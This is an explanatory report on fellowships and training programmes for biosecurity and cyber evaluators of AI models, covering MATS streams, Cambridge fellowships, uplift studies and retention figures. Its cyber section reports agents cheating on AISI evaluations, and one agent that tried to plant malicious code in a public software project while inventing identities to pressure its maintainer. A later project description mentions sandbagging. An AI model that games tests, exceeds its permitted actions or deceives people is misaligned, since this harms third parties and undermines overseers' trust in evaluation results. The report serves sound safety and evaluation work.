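# Fellowships and training programmes for biosecurity and cyber evaluators of AI

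## What biosecurity and cyber evaluators of AI do, and how people enter the work

Biosecurity and cyber evaluators of AI test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Their basic tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. AI companies run these evaluations on their own models. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also run them, as do third-party evaluators, which test models they did not develop. One third-party evaluator is SecureBio, a biosecurity research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

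The work requires knowing which steps towards a weapon or a break-in are hard, as well as how to get a language model to show its full ability and how to measure the result. People seldom learn both, so a range of fellowships, mentorship schemes, secondments and courses now aim to train "dual-skilled" evaluators who can do both.

### A biological evaluation

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and which of those steps currently stop them. In one biological threat model, someone acquires a hazardous stretch of DNA. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) turns three steps in that process into tasks for AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools and work through many steps unaided. In one task, the agent must write a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. The method is routine and harmless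 in itself, but a person assembling a hazardous sequence would need it too.

The agent gets written instructions, a Python programming environment, web search and a robot simulator for testing its script. When it submits the script, a second program checks whether the code runs and whether it handles the volumes, reagents and incubation correctly. This program gives partial credit for each criterion met, without human grading. Every model attempted the task ten times because its answers can vary between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored full marks on every run.

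Liu and colleagues also paid biologists to attempt the same tasks without AI help. The recruits had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python experience. Nine of them spent up to five hours each on the robot task and averaged 20%, while all the models averaged above 50%. The gap is partly due to the format, since the task rewards programming skill and several of the biologists made coding errors despite their experience.

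A script that passes in a simulator may still fail at the bench, so the team also tested the model's scripts on a real robot. A human assistant showed OpenAI's o4-mini-high photographs of the robot's worktop, ran the scripts it wrote and passed back any error messages. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model did better here than in simulation, probably because in simulation it worked alone and did not always test its own script.

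Refusals make such scores harder to interpret. On a task about the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, several models refused every time. A refusal is evidence about a model's safeguards, not its capability, so scoring it as a failure would make a capable model look incapable. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded refused attempts and flagged results that rested on few remaining attempts.

### A cyber evaluation

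The cyber equivalent often begins with an attacker who already has a foothold in a company's network and wants control of the rest. To test for this, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which experts have arranged machines and weaknesses into a chain of attack. Ranges go beyond the older capture-the-flag format, in which a model exploits a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data.

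One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* puts the time a human would need at about 20 hours. The score is the number of steps completed, which makes partial progress visible. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten attempts, and had also completed AISI's second range, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

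The ranges had no defenders, and the tests did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI inferred only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It left open how the model would perform against well-defended ones. The first version of the model failed on the second range, which centres on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure was poor evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. Scores also rise with the token budget, so a low score may only reflect a small budget.

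Human performance is hard to measure for comparison in cyber. AISI timed security experts on just over a third of the tasks in its suite of shorter exercises and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the six longest tasks, all of which Mythos Preview now completes every time. Evaluators have to keep building harder tests, which requires people who know what harder attacks look like.

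Evaluators also have to establish what the agent actually did. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges linked to the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes software that records each agent's actions and checks success against evidence. This is a sensible precaution, since AISI reported on its blog in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A more serious problem surfaced the same month. AISI's evaluators had given agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, both common practice in such tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs, out of 122, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI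 found no resulting harm. Faulty test instructions were part of the cause, because in some runs they led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. No one had monitoring designed to watch the runs live. AISI is now adding live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable as intended, so evaluators' work now includes containing the agents they test.

### What an uplift study demands of its staff

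The robot task and the cyber range measure what a model can do by itself. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study in a physical laboratory at the time. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the day, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic stand-ins. Nobody taught them any biology beyond safety training.

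Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

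The trial suggests that a very large effect from those models is unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

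Even this uncertain answer took a large and varied staff:

- An independent statistician made the random assignment and kept it from the investigators.
- Two coordinators who knew the assignment collected the samples and took no part in scoring, so that the people measuring them could not tell which group they came from.
- A three-person committee, also unaware of the groups, ruled on who had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis.
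- An ethics board approved the protocol, a biosafety committee assisted, and an outside advisory board weighed the risks of publishing.

The team also had to block every known AI tool for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the group's 76 members still reported occasional AI use. The laboratory staff needed to be able to do the tasks themselves. Before anyone saw which group had done better, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production fivefold to match what its own staff could achieve. Active Site, the non-profit behind the trial, has advertised for a research associate with a background in cell or molecular biology to run pilot experiments, make the biological materials and carry out the assays that score samples.

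Uplift studies done on a computer are much easier to run because they need no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds for written questions, and 47 with scientific or technical training and some knowledge of Python for coding tasks. Such studies cannot show whether people can physically carry out what they have worked out on a screen.

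### The skills employers ask for

SecureBio's researchers mentor newcomers at the research mentorship programme MATS through a stream, which is a project area led by one mentor or a small group. In MATS's *SecureBio AI*, the mentors ask applicants for evaluation projects to have language-model engineering skills and knowledge of biosecurity. They also list a background in biology or virology, and experience with AISI's *Inspect*, an open-source framework for building tests from ready-made parts (datasets, agents, tools and scorers). One of the mentors wrote a doctorate on the animal hosts of viruses that can infect humans, and another trained in genetics and computer science.

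AISI recruits more broadly for its chemical and biological team. Its *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* invites people from machine learning, the life sciences, chemistry, biosecurity, research software or experimental design, and does not require one person to cover them all. The team's specialist posts are narrower. One asks for a doctorate in virology or a related field, or equivalent practical experience. Another, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, requires both machine learning and computational biology but lists familiarity with model evaluations only as an advantage, so AISI evidently expects to teach that on the job.

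On the cyber side, AISI's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* is aimed at security experts and software engineers. AISI's *Cybersecurity Researcher* requires strong Python and experience of penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission). Applicants may not need many years of experience. A similar advertisement, *Cybersecurity Engineer*, gives the example of a penetration tester with at least one year's experience who has designed capture-the-flag challenges or ranges. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has sought someone who can build language-model agents and also understands network security.

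So many employers get the two kinds of knowledge by having specialists work together. AISI's chemical and biological team includes virologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers and behavioural scientists. In SecureBio's *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity*, the engineer runs the tests and passes odd results to subject experts. Each specialist still needs to know enough about the other's field to notice when something is wrong, and a short programme can reasonably aim to teach that.

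Laboratory biologists who move into evaluation usually lack practice in building agents, running them many times and getting the best performance out of a model. They can learn much of this quickly. AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect is public and has many worked examples, and a biologist who already writes some Python could plausibly run an existing evaluation within days and build a simple one within weeks. Reliable programming takes longer to learn, as the errors biologists made in ABC-Bench suggest. Penetration testers often already know how to code but need to learn experimental method, such as using fair baselines and repeated runs.

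Machine-learning engineers take longer to become evaluators than virologists or penetration testers do. They have to learn which step of a protocol tends to fail, or which small foothold in a network an attacker could exploit, and people mostly learn this through years of practice. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives a rough indication of the difficulty, as about 6% of its novices completed the core laboratory tasks in eight weeks. They had no teacher, though, and more than half of them learned to keep cells alive, so a taught course should do better. On balance, a programme of a few months seems better suited to turning a virologist or a penetration tester into an evaluator than to giving an engineer a virologist's judgement.

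AISI's chemical and biological staff must pass Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance. Applicants must normally have lived in the UK for at least five of the past ten years, so a foreign graduate of a London fellowship may have all the listed skills and still be ineligible.

### How many people do this work

Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, counted about 160 people worldwide in 2026 whose full-time job is to reduce biological risks to humanity's survival. His rough count leaves out people who have other duties besides biosecurity and people whose work helps only indirectly. Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs training programmes for scientists, said in August 2026 that "fewer than 200" people work full-time on catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens, but did not say who had counted them. Coefficient Giving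 funds the relevant Renaissance programme, so this figure may come from Bakerlee's count.

Both figures cover a wider field than evaluation, including people who stockpile respirators or work on the early detection of outbreaks. Bakerlee's criteria may also exclude a virologist at an AI company who has other duties. Bakerlee says biosecurity work seldom requires a biology background. That may well be true of stockpiling, but the advertisements for evaluators suggest that evaluation often does require one. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for cyber evaluators of AI.

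### Routes into the work, and how to count their results

Some people go straight from a laboratory, a security firm or a software job into an evaluation team. Others take one of these routes:

- Research mentorship schemes such as MATS pair a newcomer with a working researcher.
- Short biosecurity fellowships, including several in Cambridge and London, support a supervised project.
- RAND, an American policy research organisation, takes fellows into an institution that itself evaluates models.
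- Policy fellowships such as Horizon place technical experts in US policy jobs.
- A secondment lends a specialist to a government institute for a fixed period, after which the person normally returns to their employer.
- Anthropic and OpenAI run fellowships of their own.
- Universities and training providers offer degrees and short courses, and some cyber students can get scholarships.

In this report, a graduate is anyone who has completed a programme, whatever they do next. A placement is a graduate's first position afterwards, though policy fellowships also use the word for the post they arrange during the fellowship. Field retention is the share of graduates still working in a broad field, such as AI safety, biosecurity or technology policy, at a stated later date. Evaluation retention is the share of graduates doing biosecurity or cyber evaluation of AI models at that date.

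Suppose ten people complete a fellowship. Four take first jobs testing AI models, three go into AI policy, two into other biosecurity research and one into a drug company. Two years later, two of the four testers are still testing, one has moved to AI policy and one has left for a software firm. The other six are still in the same kind of work. Eight of the ten now work in AI safety, biosecurity or technology policy, so field retention at two years is 80%. Only two still test models, so evaluation retention is 20%. The programme could truthfully advertise the 80% figure while supplying only two working evaluators. It could also report evaluation retention of 50% by counting only the four who began in evaluation.

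## MATS: research mentorship and its biosecurity track

MATS is a non-profit that pairs newcomers to AI safety with working researchers for ten to twelve weeks of full-time research. Its first programme ran in the winter of 2021–22, and its early fellows mostly studied alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. In autumn 2026 MATS opened a biosecurity track. Fellows on some of the track's projects learn to evaluate models, but most projects concern other parts of biosecurity, such as screening DNA orders, detecting new pathogens and protecting people from infection.

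MATS counted 527 alumni in May 2026, and by August it said it had supported more than 630 researchers. The summer cohort probably accounts for most of the increase. It had 120 fellows according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises MATS's own materials. The August total may therefore include people who had not yet finished.

### From application to extension

Applicants start with a general form, which takes an hour or two. They choose one or more of seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Those who get through then apply to as many streams within those tracks as they like. MATS's *Autumn 2026* compares this stage to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors can ask for a coding test, a writing sample, a work test or an interview before making an offer. MATS takes people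 of any nationality and does not require experience in AI safety.

Project selection varies by mentor. Anthropic mentors pitch ideas at the start, and fellows try them out for about a week before stating a preference. Some biosecurity mentors offer a short list, and others expect the fellow to propose something. The process matters to aspiring evaluators because a fellow in a stream with mixed interests may never work on an evaluation.

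Fellows learn mainly by carrying out one project under supervision. During the main programme, a fellow normally meets the mentor for at least an hour a week, although some biosecurity mentors offer half an hour. A MATS research manager also meets most fellows weekly to help with planning and obstacles. The programme includes workshops and seminars, but no taught course in virology or penetration testing. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium.

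In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its early programmes, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. The less helpful mentors tended to have very little time or little mentoring experience. A half-hour weekly meeting is therefore a drawback, especially for fellows new to biology or model testing.

Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which starts about two weeks after the main programme. MATS said in its call for autumn applications that over 80% of fellows receive an extension, but in *Autumn 2026* it said that roughly 80% of fellows who apply for one are accepted. If 90% of fellows applied, an 80% acceptance rate would mean that only 72% of the cohort received extensions.

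Much of an evaluator's training may happen during the extension. When MATS reviewed its 2024 extension, fellows said they had only begun to build momentum after ten weeks and were far from publishable results. Ten weeks is probably enough for a prototype evaluation or one part of a full evaluation, such as the human baselines.

MATS pays a stipend and covers housing, meals and travel during the main programme. It also provides a compute budget for using AI models and renting chips, which evaluators need for repeated runs. The terms have improved quickly, based on a comparison of the calls for the summer 2026 and winter 2027 programmes with the autumn terms.

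| Programme | Length | Stipend | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 in technical tracks |
| Extension (autumn 2026 terms) | 6 to 12 months | $7,680 a month | $8,000 a month |

### The residency

In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months for people with a substantial body of work. It plans to take up to 30 residents a year across three intakes. The Bridge route is for experienced researchers moving into AI safety from a neighbouring field. The Anchor route is a two-year staff research post, which MATS says is meant for evaluators, among others. The Incubation route is for researchers founding a new organisation or research agenda.

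Bridge looks like the best fit for a mid-career virologist or security researcher, although MATS's examples of neighbouring fields are machine learning, policy and governance. Applicants need not have published their best work. This should help people from government laboratories and security firms, who often cannot publish.

Two years would give a resident time to build an evaluation, collect human baselines and repeat the test on newer models. The first application round closed on 31 October 2026, with final offers due in late December and the first residents due to start in early 2027.

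### What the biosecurity track covers

MATS opened the biosecurity track because it thinks AI has changed the biological threat, citing AI models trained on biological data, language models that increasingly help with laboratory work, and AI tools for biological design. It wanted technical projects with a realistic chance of making a difference within 6 to 12 months.

The track has six research areas:

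- surveillance for dangerous pathogens
- discovery of antiviral drugs
- screening of DNA orders
- protective equipment and other physical defences
- policy and forecasting
- testing biological AI models for dangerous capabilities, together with technical defences

Evaluation is part of one of the six areas. In May 2026 the track listed seven streams. Only one, led by a scientist at the AI company Lila Sciences, was mainly about evaluating models and reducing the risks they pose. Two more offered evaluation as one of several options. A fourth was about forecasting which dangerous biotechnologies AI might make possible, and the other three dealt with detection or physical defence.

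MATS has not published how many fellows the track had. Its summer programme had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. At the same ratio, the eight or so mentors in these seven streams would have taken about ten fellows in the autumn, of whom perhaps one to four would have worked on evaluation. This is a rough guess, since mentors take different numbers of fellows and the list may have changed before the cohort began. The cohort finished on 4 December 2026, too recently for its fellows to have any employment record.

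### Streams that teach evaluation

MATS publishes a description of each stream, usually under the mentor's name. In his stream, David Peinador Veiga, a scientist at Lila, offers projects on dangerous-capability evaluations, safeguards and the science of evaluation.

One of his evaluation problems concerns new science. Most tests compare a model's answer with a known correct one, but no such answer exists when a model proposes something nobody has discovered. A fellow might look for ways to tell when a model has moved beyond recalling or recombining its training data. Developers could then run extra safety checks when this happens.

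The projects on evaluation science deal with tests that have stopped measuring what they should. A test may have become so easy that it no longer separates one model from another, or its answers may have leaked into the training data. A model may also be "sandbagging", or deliberately performing below its ability. Sometimes a refusal or a software fault looks like a lack of skill. Fellows would build checks for one or more of these problems and try them on public benchmarks.

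Peinador Veiga requires fellows to have solid Python and statistics skills and experience with language models. Knowledge of biology, chemistry or materials helps but is not required, because fellows can consult subject experts. His doctorate is in theoretical physics, and he later developed biosafety evaluations that appeared in the published safety reports for Meta's Muse Spark and several Claude models. People with quantitative training can do useful work on biological evaluations without a biology degree, at least when they can consult biologists. That makes a short programme more promising for engineers than would be expected from the novices' laboratory results alone.

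SecureBio's AI team leads another evaluation stream. In MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, it appears in both the biosecurity and the empirical tracks for winter 2027. The projects that MATS gives as examples include:

- working out how trends in computing power affect the spread of dangerous biological capabilities
- measuring the novelty and plausibility of a model's scientific ideas
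- comparing the filters that different AI companies use to block misuse
- measuring how much harmless knowledge a model loses when its developer tries to remove hazardous material

Seth Donoughe, SecureBio's director of AI, and Luca Righetti led a similar stream before SecureBio's current one. MATS's *Luca Righetti, Seth Donoughe* lists threat models, reviews of companies' safety reports and the design of randomised trials among the work on offer, so MATS fellows could work on biological evaluation before the biosecurity track existed. Some of the evaluators who now train in the track would probably have trained at MATS without it.

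### Measuring uplift

By November 2026 MATS had added a stream from Active Site, which ran the novice laboratory trial. Fellows will work with data from Active Site's new 2026 study of novices, including chat logs, weekly laboratory notes, surveys and results for each task. In MATS's *Active Site*, the mentors suggest looking for the behaviour that best predicts progress, such as skill at getting useful answers from a model. In another project, a fellow would estimate how the same participants might have done with a different AI model, then check the method against real results the fellow had set aside.

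The most ambitious proposal is a simulated laboratory. A user or an AI agent would choose an experimental step, and the simulation would return an outcome based on what happened to comparable people in the real study. This could give a quick estimate for each new model, whereas Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions to test the models of mid-2025. But the simulation would be based on how people worked with older models. A newer model might suggest an approach that no participant had tried, and the data would then be little help in predicting the result.

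These projects teach fellows to analyse an uplift study, which is only part of running one. A twelve-week fellowship leaves little time for a whole trial. Active Site also offers only half an hour of individual mentoring a week and wants people who have already led a research project. The stream is therefore better suited to a trained scientist who needs experience with AI data than to a beginner.

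Fellows could also work on uplift with Byron Cohen, a biosecurity adviser at DARPA, the US defence research agency. MATS's *Byron Cohen* lists evaluation as one of many possible projects, ranging from tracing the source of an outbreak to speeding up clinical trials. The evaluation project covers long tasks for which nobody can define success in advance or automate the scoring. Cohen meets his fellow for half an hour twice a week but does not help with machine-learning code, so the fellow must already be able to program or find technical help elsewhere.

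### Streams that lead to other biosecurity work

Companies that make DNA to order commonly check requests against known hazardous sequences. An AI tool could help someone design a sequence that has the same harmful function but looks different enough to pass the check. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is developing screening that predicts what a sequence does, and it takes on MATS fellows to work on the problem. The projects listed on MATS's *Gary Abel* page include studying how protein models represent biological function internally and building AI agents that assess unknown sequences.

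Fourth Eon also offers projects on evaluating biological AI models. MATS's *Fourth Eon Biosecurity* gives the example of a benchmark for how well models predict the function of proteins that differ more and more from natural ones. A fellow who chose this project would learn to build and run a model evaluation, though for specialised biological models and with the aim of improving DNA screening. Abel requires some grounding in biological sequences and structures as well as Python, so this is one of the few streams where fellows need both biology and programming from the start.

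MATS has another DNA-screening stream with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which develops open-source screening software. The stream offers four projects: checking customers' identities, mapping DNA suppliers worldwide, securing the software on benchtop DNA printers, and explaining to suppliers why the software has flagged an order (MATS, *IBBIS*). The identity project includes creating fake customers to see whether the checks catch them. This resembles evaluation work, but it tests a safeguard rather than a model's dangerous capabilities.

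Fellows can join SecureBio's detection team, which looks for pathogens in very large volumes of genetic data. According to MATS's *Evan Fields*, the team generates about 50 billion pairs of DNA readings a week. Running even a medium-sized AI model once on every reading could be extremely expensive, so one project works out where AI is worth the cost. Another uses a language model trained on genomes to flag sequences to which it assigns a low probability, since these may come from something new. Fields discourages applicants who care more about publishing than about doing useful work.

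The physical-defence streams are the least related to AI evaluation. In MATS's *Aman Patel, Adin Richards*, two Coefficient Giving staff members propose projects such as compiling data on improvised air filters and testing instructions for building a clean room at home. MATS's *Jacob Swett* covers germicidal ultraviolet light, disinfectant vapours, nasal sprays and similar countermeasures. This work may prevent as much harm as evaluation does, but because the biosecurity track includes it, the number of people who complete the track will overstate the number who have learned to test AI models.

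### Confidentiality and review before publication

Biosecurity research can produce information hazards, which are true findings that could help someone cause harm. Mentors in the track agree rules on publication and disclosure with their fellows early in the programme. Fourth Eon also requires fellows to sign an agreement covering confidentiality and pre-publication review.

In such a review, the organisation checks a draft before release for details that could be misused. A paper on DNA screening might, for example, reveal which altered sequences a screening tool misses. The author may then have to remove the details or restrict who can read them. Abel says such agreements are common in biosecurity and let his team share sensitive material with fellows. Donoughe and Righetti warned applicants that their work might become memos and briefings for decision-makers instead of academic papers.

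A fellow may therefore leave with little to show a future employer and have to rely on a mentor's recommendation. Confidentiality also makes a programme harder to judge from outside, because someone who counts only published papers would miss an evaluator whose best work went privately to a government or an AI company.

### Cyber evaluation at MATS

MATS has no cyber equivalent of the biosecurity track. Its systems security track is about protecting the data centres, chips and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) that AI depends on. MATS's *Systems Security* distinguishes this from "AI security", meaning jailbreaking and resistance to manipulated inputs. One project aims to infer a model's output text from a chip's radio signals, sound or power use. Fellows need deep expertise in a field such as cryptography or vulnerability research, but machine-learning experience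 is optional. They might make good cyber evaluators later, but most of the track does not teach them to test models.

The autumn 2026 track included one stream on cyber benchmarks, led by Asymmetric Security. The mentors argue in MATS's *Asymmetric Security* that existing benchmarks are unrealistic, partly because most data on real attacks is private. Their fellows were to build tests from the company's own work on real incidents. The mentors required experience of implementing AI evaluations but only a strong interest in cybersecurity, so they were looking for evaluators who could learn security. The benchmarks measure how well models defend, unlike dangerous-capability evaluations, but the skill of turning a real incident into a task that can be scored should carry over to those evaluations.

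Daniel Kang, a MATS mentor and computer scientist at the University of Illinois, created CVE-Bench, an offensive cyber evaluation that measures whether AI agents can find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. MATS's *Daniel Kang* describes a security project to hack AI products already in use, to show that they are insecure, and a benchmark project on how well the skills that models learn through trial and error transfer to new tasks. A fellow would learn relevant methods in either project but might not produce a cyber capability evaluation.

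The empirical track offers more general training in evaluation. MATS says its projects can produce evaluation suites for AI companies, governments and evaluation organisations. MATS has listed Cozmin Ududec, who leads AISI's work on the science of evaluation, as a mentor. According to MATS, his interests include predicting when a model will cross a capability threshold and using hints to measure partial progress. If an agent gets stuck halfway through a cyber range, an evaluator could give it a hint and see whether it completes the rest. This would show whether the agent lacked one piece of knowledge or many. Because MATS trains evaluators in several tracks, counting them would require looking at individual projects.

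### What happened to earlier alumni

MATS's most detailed public evidence about alumni careers comes from its 2024 survey of the first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are not trustworthy), and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

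The response rate implies that about 157 alumni were eligible and that about 85 did not reply. Nobody knows what those 85 were doing, but the extremes are easy to work out:

- If none of them worked in either category, the share among all alumni was 56 out of 157, or 36%.
- If all of them did, the share was 141 out of 157, or 90%.

The true figure was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the overall share would have been about 57%. The range for jobs and internships, excluding independent research, is 22% to 76%.

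In a smaller follow-up about five months after the 2024 extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 participants. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three had no job. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, which can mean anything from a well-funded project to a gap between jobs. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and had done so. MATS had selected these participants from 50 applicants for the extension, so results for the whole cohort may have been worse. However, the numbers are small, and MATS has since lengthened the extension from 4 months to between 6 and 12 months.

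In the 2024 survey, most respondents who had published alignment research said that their work possibly or probably would not have appeared without MATS. One respondent credited the programme with the existence of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. These answers are weak evidence that MATS made the difference, because the people who gained most may have been more likely to reply, and someone able enough to win a place might have found another way into the field.

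In its call for autumn 2026 applications, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 are working in AI safety or security. A few months earlier, it had given about 80% as the share of all alumni. Leaving out more recent graduates is reasonable because many may still be on extensions, but it means the figure doesn't show how many of them work in the field.

MATS did not explain how it had counted when it made the 80% claim. After the 2024 survey, it said it was separately researching where each former fellow had ended up, using mostly public information. If the 80% comes from that research, it may not be affected by missing survey replies. MATS would still have had to decide whether to count PhD students, unfunded independent researchers and engineers at AI companies. People with no public profile would also be hard to classify.

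For the 80% figure to hold among the 157 alumni in the 2024 survey, about 126 would have to be in the field, including 70 of the 85 who did not reply. The share in the field would then be slightly higher among non-respondents (82%) than among respondents (78%). This is possible, since the newer claim also covers later cohorts and some early alumni may have found safety jobs after 2024. But without a counting method, 80% is best treated as MATS's own estimate of field retention.

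None of these figures measures how many fellows stay in evaluation work, and the biosecurity track opened too late for any of its fellows to be included in the 80%. Autumn fellows who take the extension will finish between about June and December 2027, so MATS could not report most of their first jobs before then.

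## Short biosecurity fellowships in Cambridge and London

In January 2026, eight months before MATS began its biosecurity track, ERA and a small group called the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub opened a full-time fellowship on AI and biosecurity in Cambridge, England. ERA had run AI fellowships in the city for about five years. In August, Pivotal, a London organisation also known for AI safety fellowships, started a biosecurity fellowship that is mostly about physical defences against disease.

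### How the Cambridge fellowship began

Grace Braithwaite, who had left medicine for an operations job in Cambridge, and Sandy Hickson, a genetics PhD student, founded the Hub as a local club in November 2023. In *Cambridge Biosecurity Hub*, Braithwaite explained that they started a reading group and a set of eight-week, part-time projects in January 2024, before they had a budget. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave an early grant of £9,430 for a course and events. It later backed a full-time post, which Braithwaite took up in November 2025.

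She and her colleagues kept noticing that people who wanted to try biosecurity research had few fellowships to apply for. ERA had an office, research managers and experience of choosing fellows, and the Hub had a wide network of biosecurity contacts. Together they set up the "AIxBiosecurity" fellowship, named after "AIxBio", the field's shorthand for work on the risks and uses of AI in biology.

### Terms, selection and supervision

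The first round ran for eight weeks, from 26 January to 20 March 2026. Fellows received £5,250 plus accommodation, travel and meals during working hours, according to ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship*. The second round began on 6 July and lasted ten weeks. EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026), a notice from an American engineering-biology consortium, gives the salary as £34,125 a year, pro rata. That is about £6,560 for the ten weeks, or £656 a week, the same rate as in the first round. ERA's AI fellowship in early 2027 will pay more, £10,000 for ten weeks, but ERA does not list free accommodation among the benefits.

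ERA selected fellows through a written application followed by interviews. In the winter round, it planned to make final offers within about three weeks of the deadline. Anyone aged 18 or over with a background in policy, the life sciences, public health or machine learning could apply. ERA particularly wanted PhD students, early-career researchers and professionals moving from neighbouring fields. These criteria would admit both a virologist who wants to learn model testing and a policy analyst who doesn't want to test models.

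Each fellow had a mentor from an AI or biosecurity organisation and a research manager from ERA. Fellows could work alone or in a group, and ERA ran workshops on research skills. It did not advertise laboratory training or a course in building evaluations, so fellows' experience of evaluation depended on their project, as it does at MATS.

ERA suggested four kinds of project for the winter round:

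- designing evaluation frameworks for AI models that raise biosecurity concerns
- governing biological AI that has both useful and harmful applications
- mapping the threats that AI research tools create
- designing protective measures that use AI, such as early warning systems and contact tracing

Only one of the four is about evaluation, and its "framework" could be anything from a working test to a paper on how to design tests. A fellow who wrote the paper would learn much less about running agents and scoring their work than one who built the test.

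### The size of the cohorts

Neither ERA nor the Hub gave the number of biosecurity fellows when advertising the two rounds, nor did Braithwaite when reporting on the first. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists 26 people and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24, but all were in the separate AI fellowship. Each of that fellowship's three tracks had seven to ten people in both rounds.

According to the job listing *AIxBio Research Managers*, which advertised part-time posts in Cambridge in spring 2026, each manager supports five to eight projects. Two managers could have supported 10 to 16 biosecurity projects. This evidence is weak because the listing also covers AI safety and governance, and an AI model wrote its text. A cohort of 7 to 16 people seems likely.

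The number of evaluation projects is even less certain, since the biosecurity projects do not appear in ERA's lists either. If fellows split evenly among the four suggested directions, two to four in each cohort worked on evaluation. ERA's AI fellowship does not clearly add to the total, because none of its 24 summer project titles mentions biology or cyberattacks. At least four of those projects did involve evaluation, including one with two AISI researchers on misaligned behaviour in deployed models, and the fellows on them learned skills that biosecurity and cyber evaluators need.

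### The "around half" figure

In spring 2026 Braithwaite reported that around half of the winter cohort were in biosecurity jobs. She was writing no more than about seven weeks after the fellowship ended, since she also reminded readers of a funding deadline on 11 May. A placement rate that high would be impressive for a new programme, but it is difficult to interpret without knowing how many fellows there were and what they did before.

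"Around half" would mean about four of eight fellows, or about eight of 16. With eight fellows, one person more or fewer would change the share by 12.5 percentage points. But the organiser of such a small programme probably knows what happened to nearly everyone, so her figure may be less affected by missing replies than MATS's alumni survey.

Some of the fellows may already have had biosecurity jobs. Braithwaite did not say how many had, and seven weeks is a short time to find and start a new job. For example, one of the winter fellows in ERA's AI fellowship works on safeguards at Anthropic and another works at AISI, according to their profiles. If they held those jobs before they came to Cambridge, a count of fellows "now in AI safety jobs" would include two people whose employment had not changed.

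Braithwaite also did not define "biosecurity jobs". She describes her own move from medicine to running the Hub as a move into full-time biosecurity work, so she may well count organising and policy jobs as well as research jobs. She did not say how many of the fellows' jobs involve testing AI models.

The two numbers could be far apart. Suppose, hypothetically, that the cohort had 12 fellows and six had biosecurity jobs in May. If two of them already had those jobs before the fellowship, four had found new ones. If a quarter of those new jobs were in evaluation, the same as evaluation's share of the suggested projects, the fellowship would have produced one evaluator. The real number could be zero, or higher than one if evaluation teams were hiring faster than other employers.

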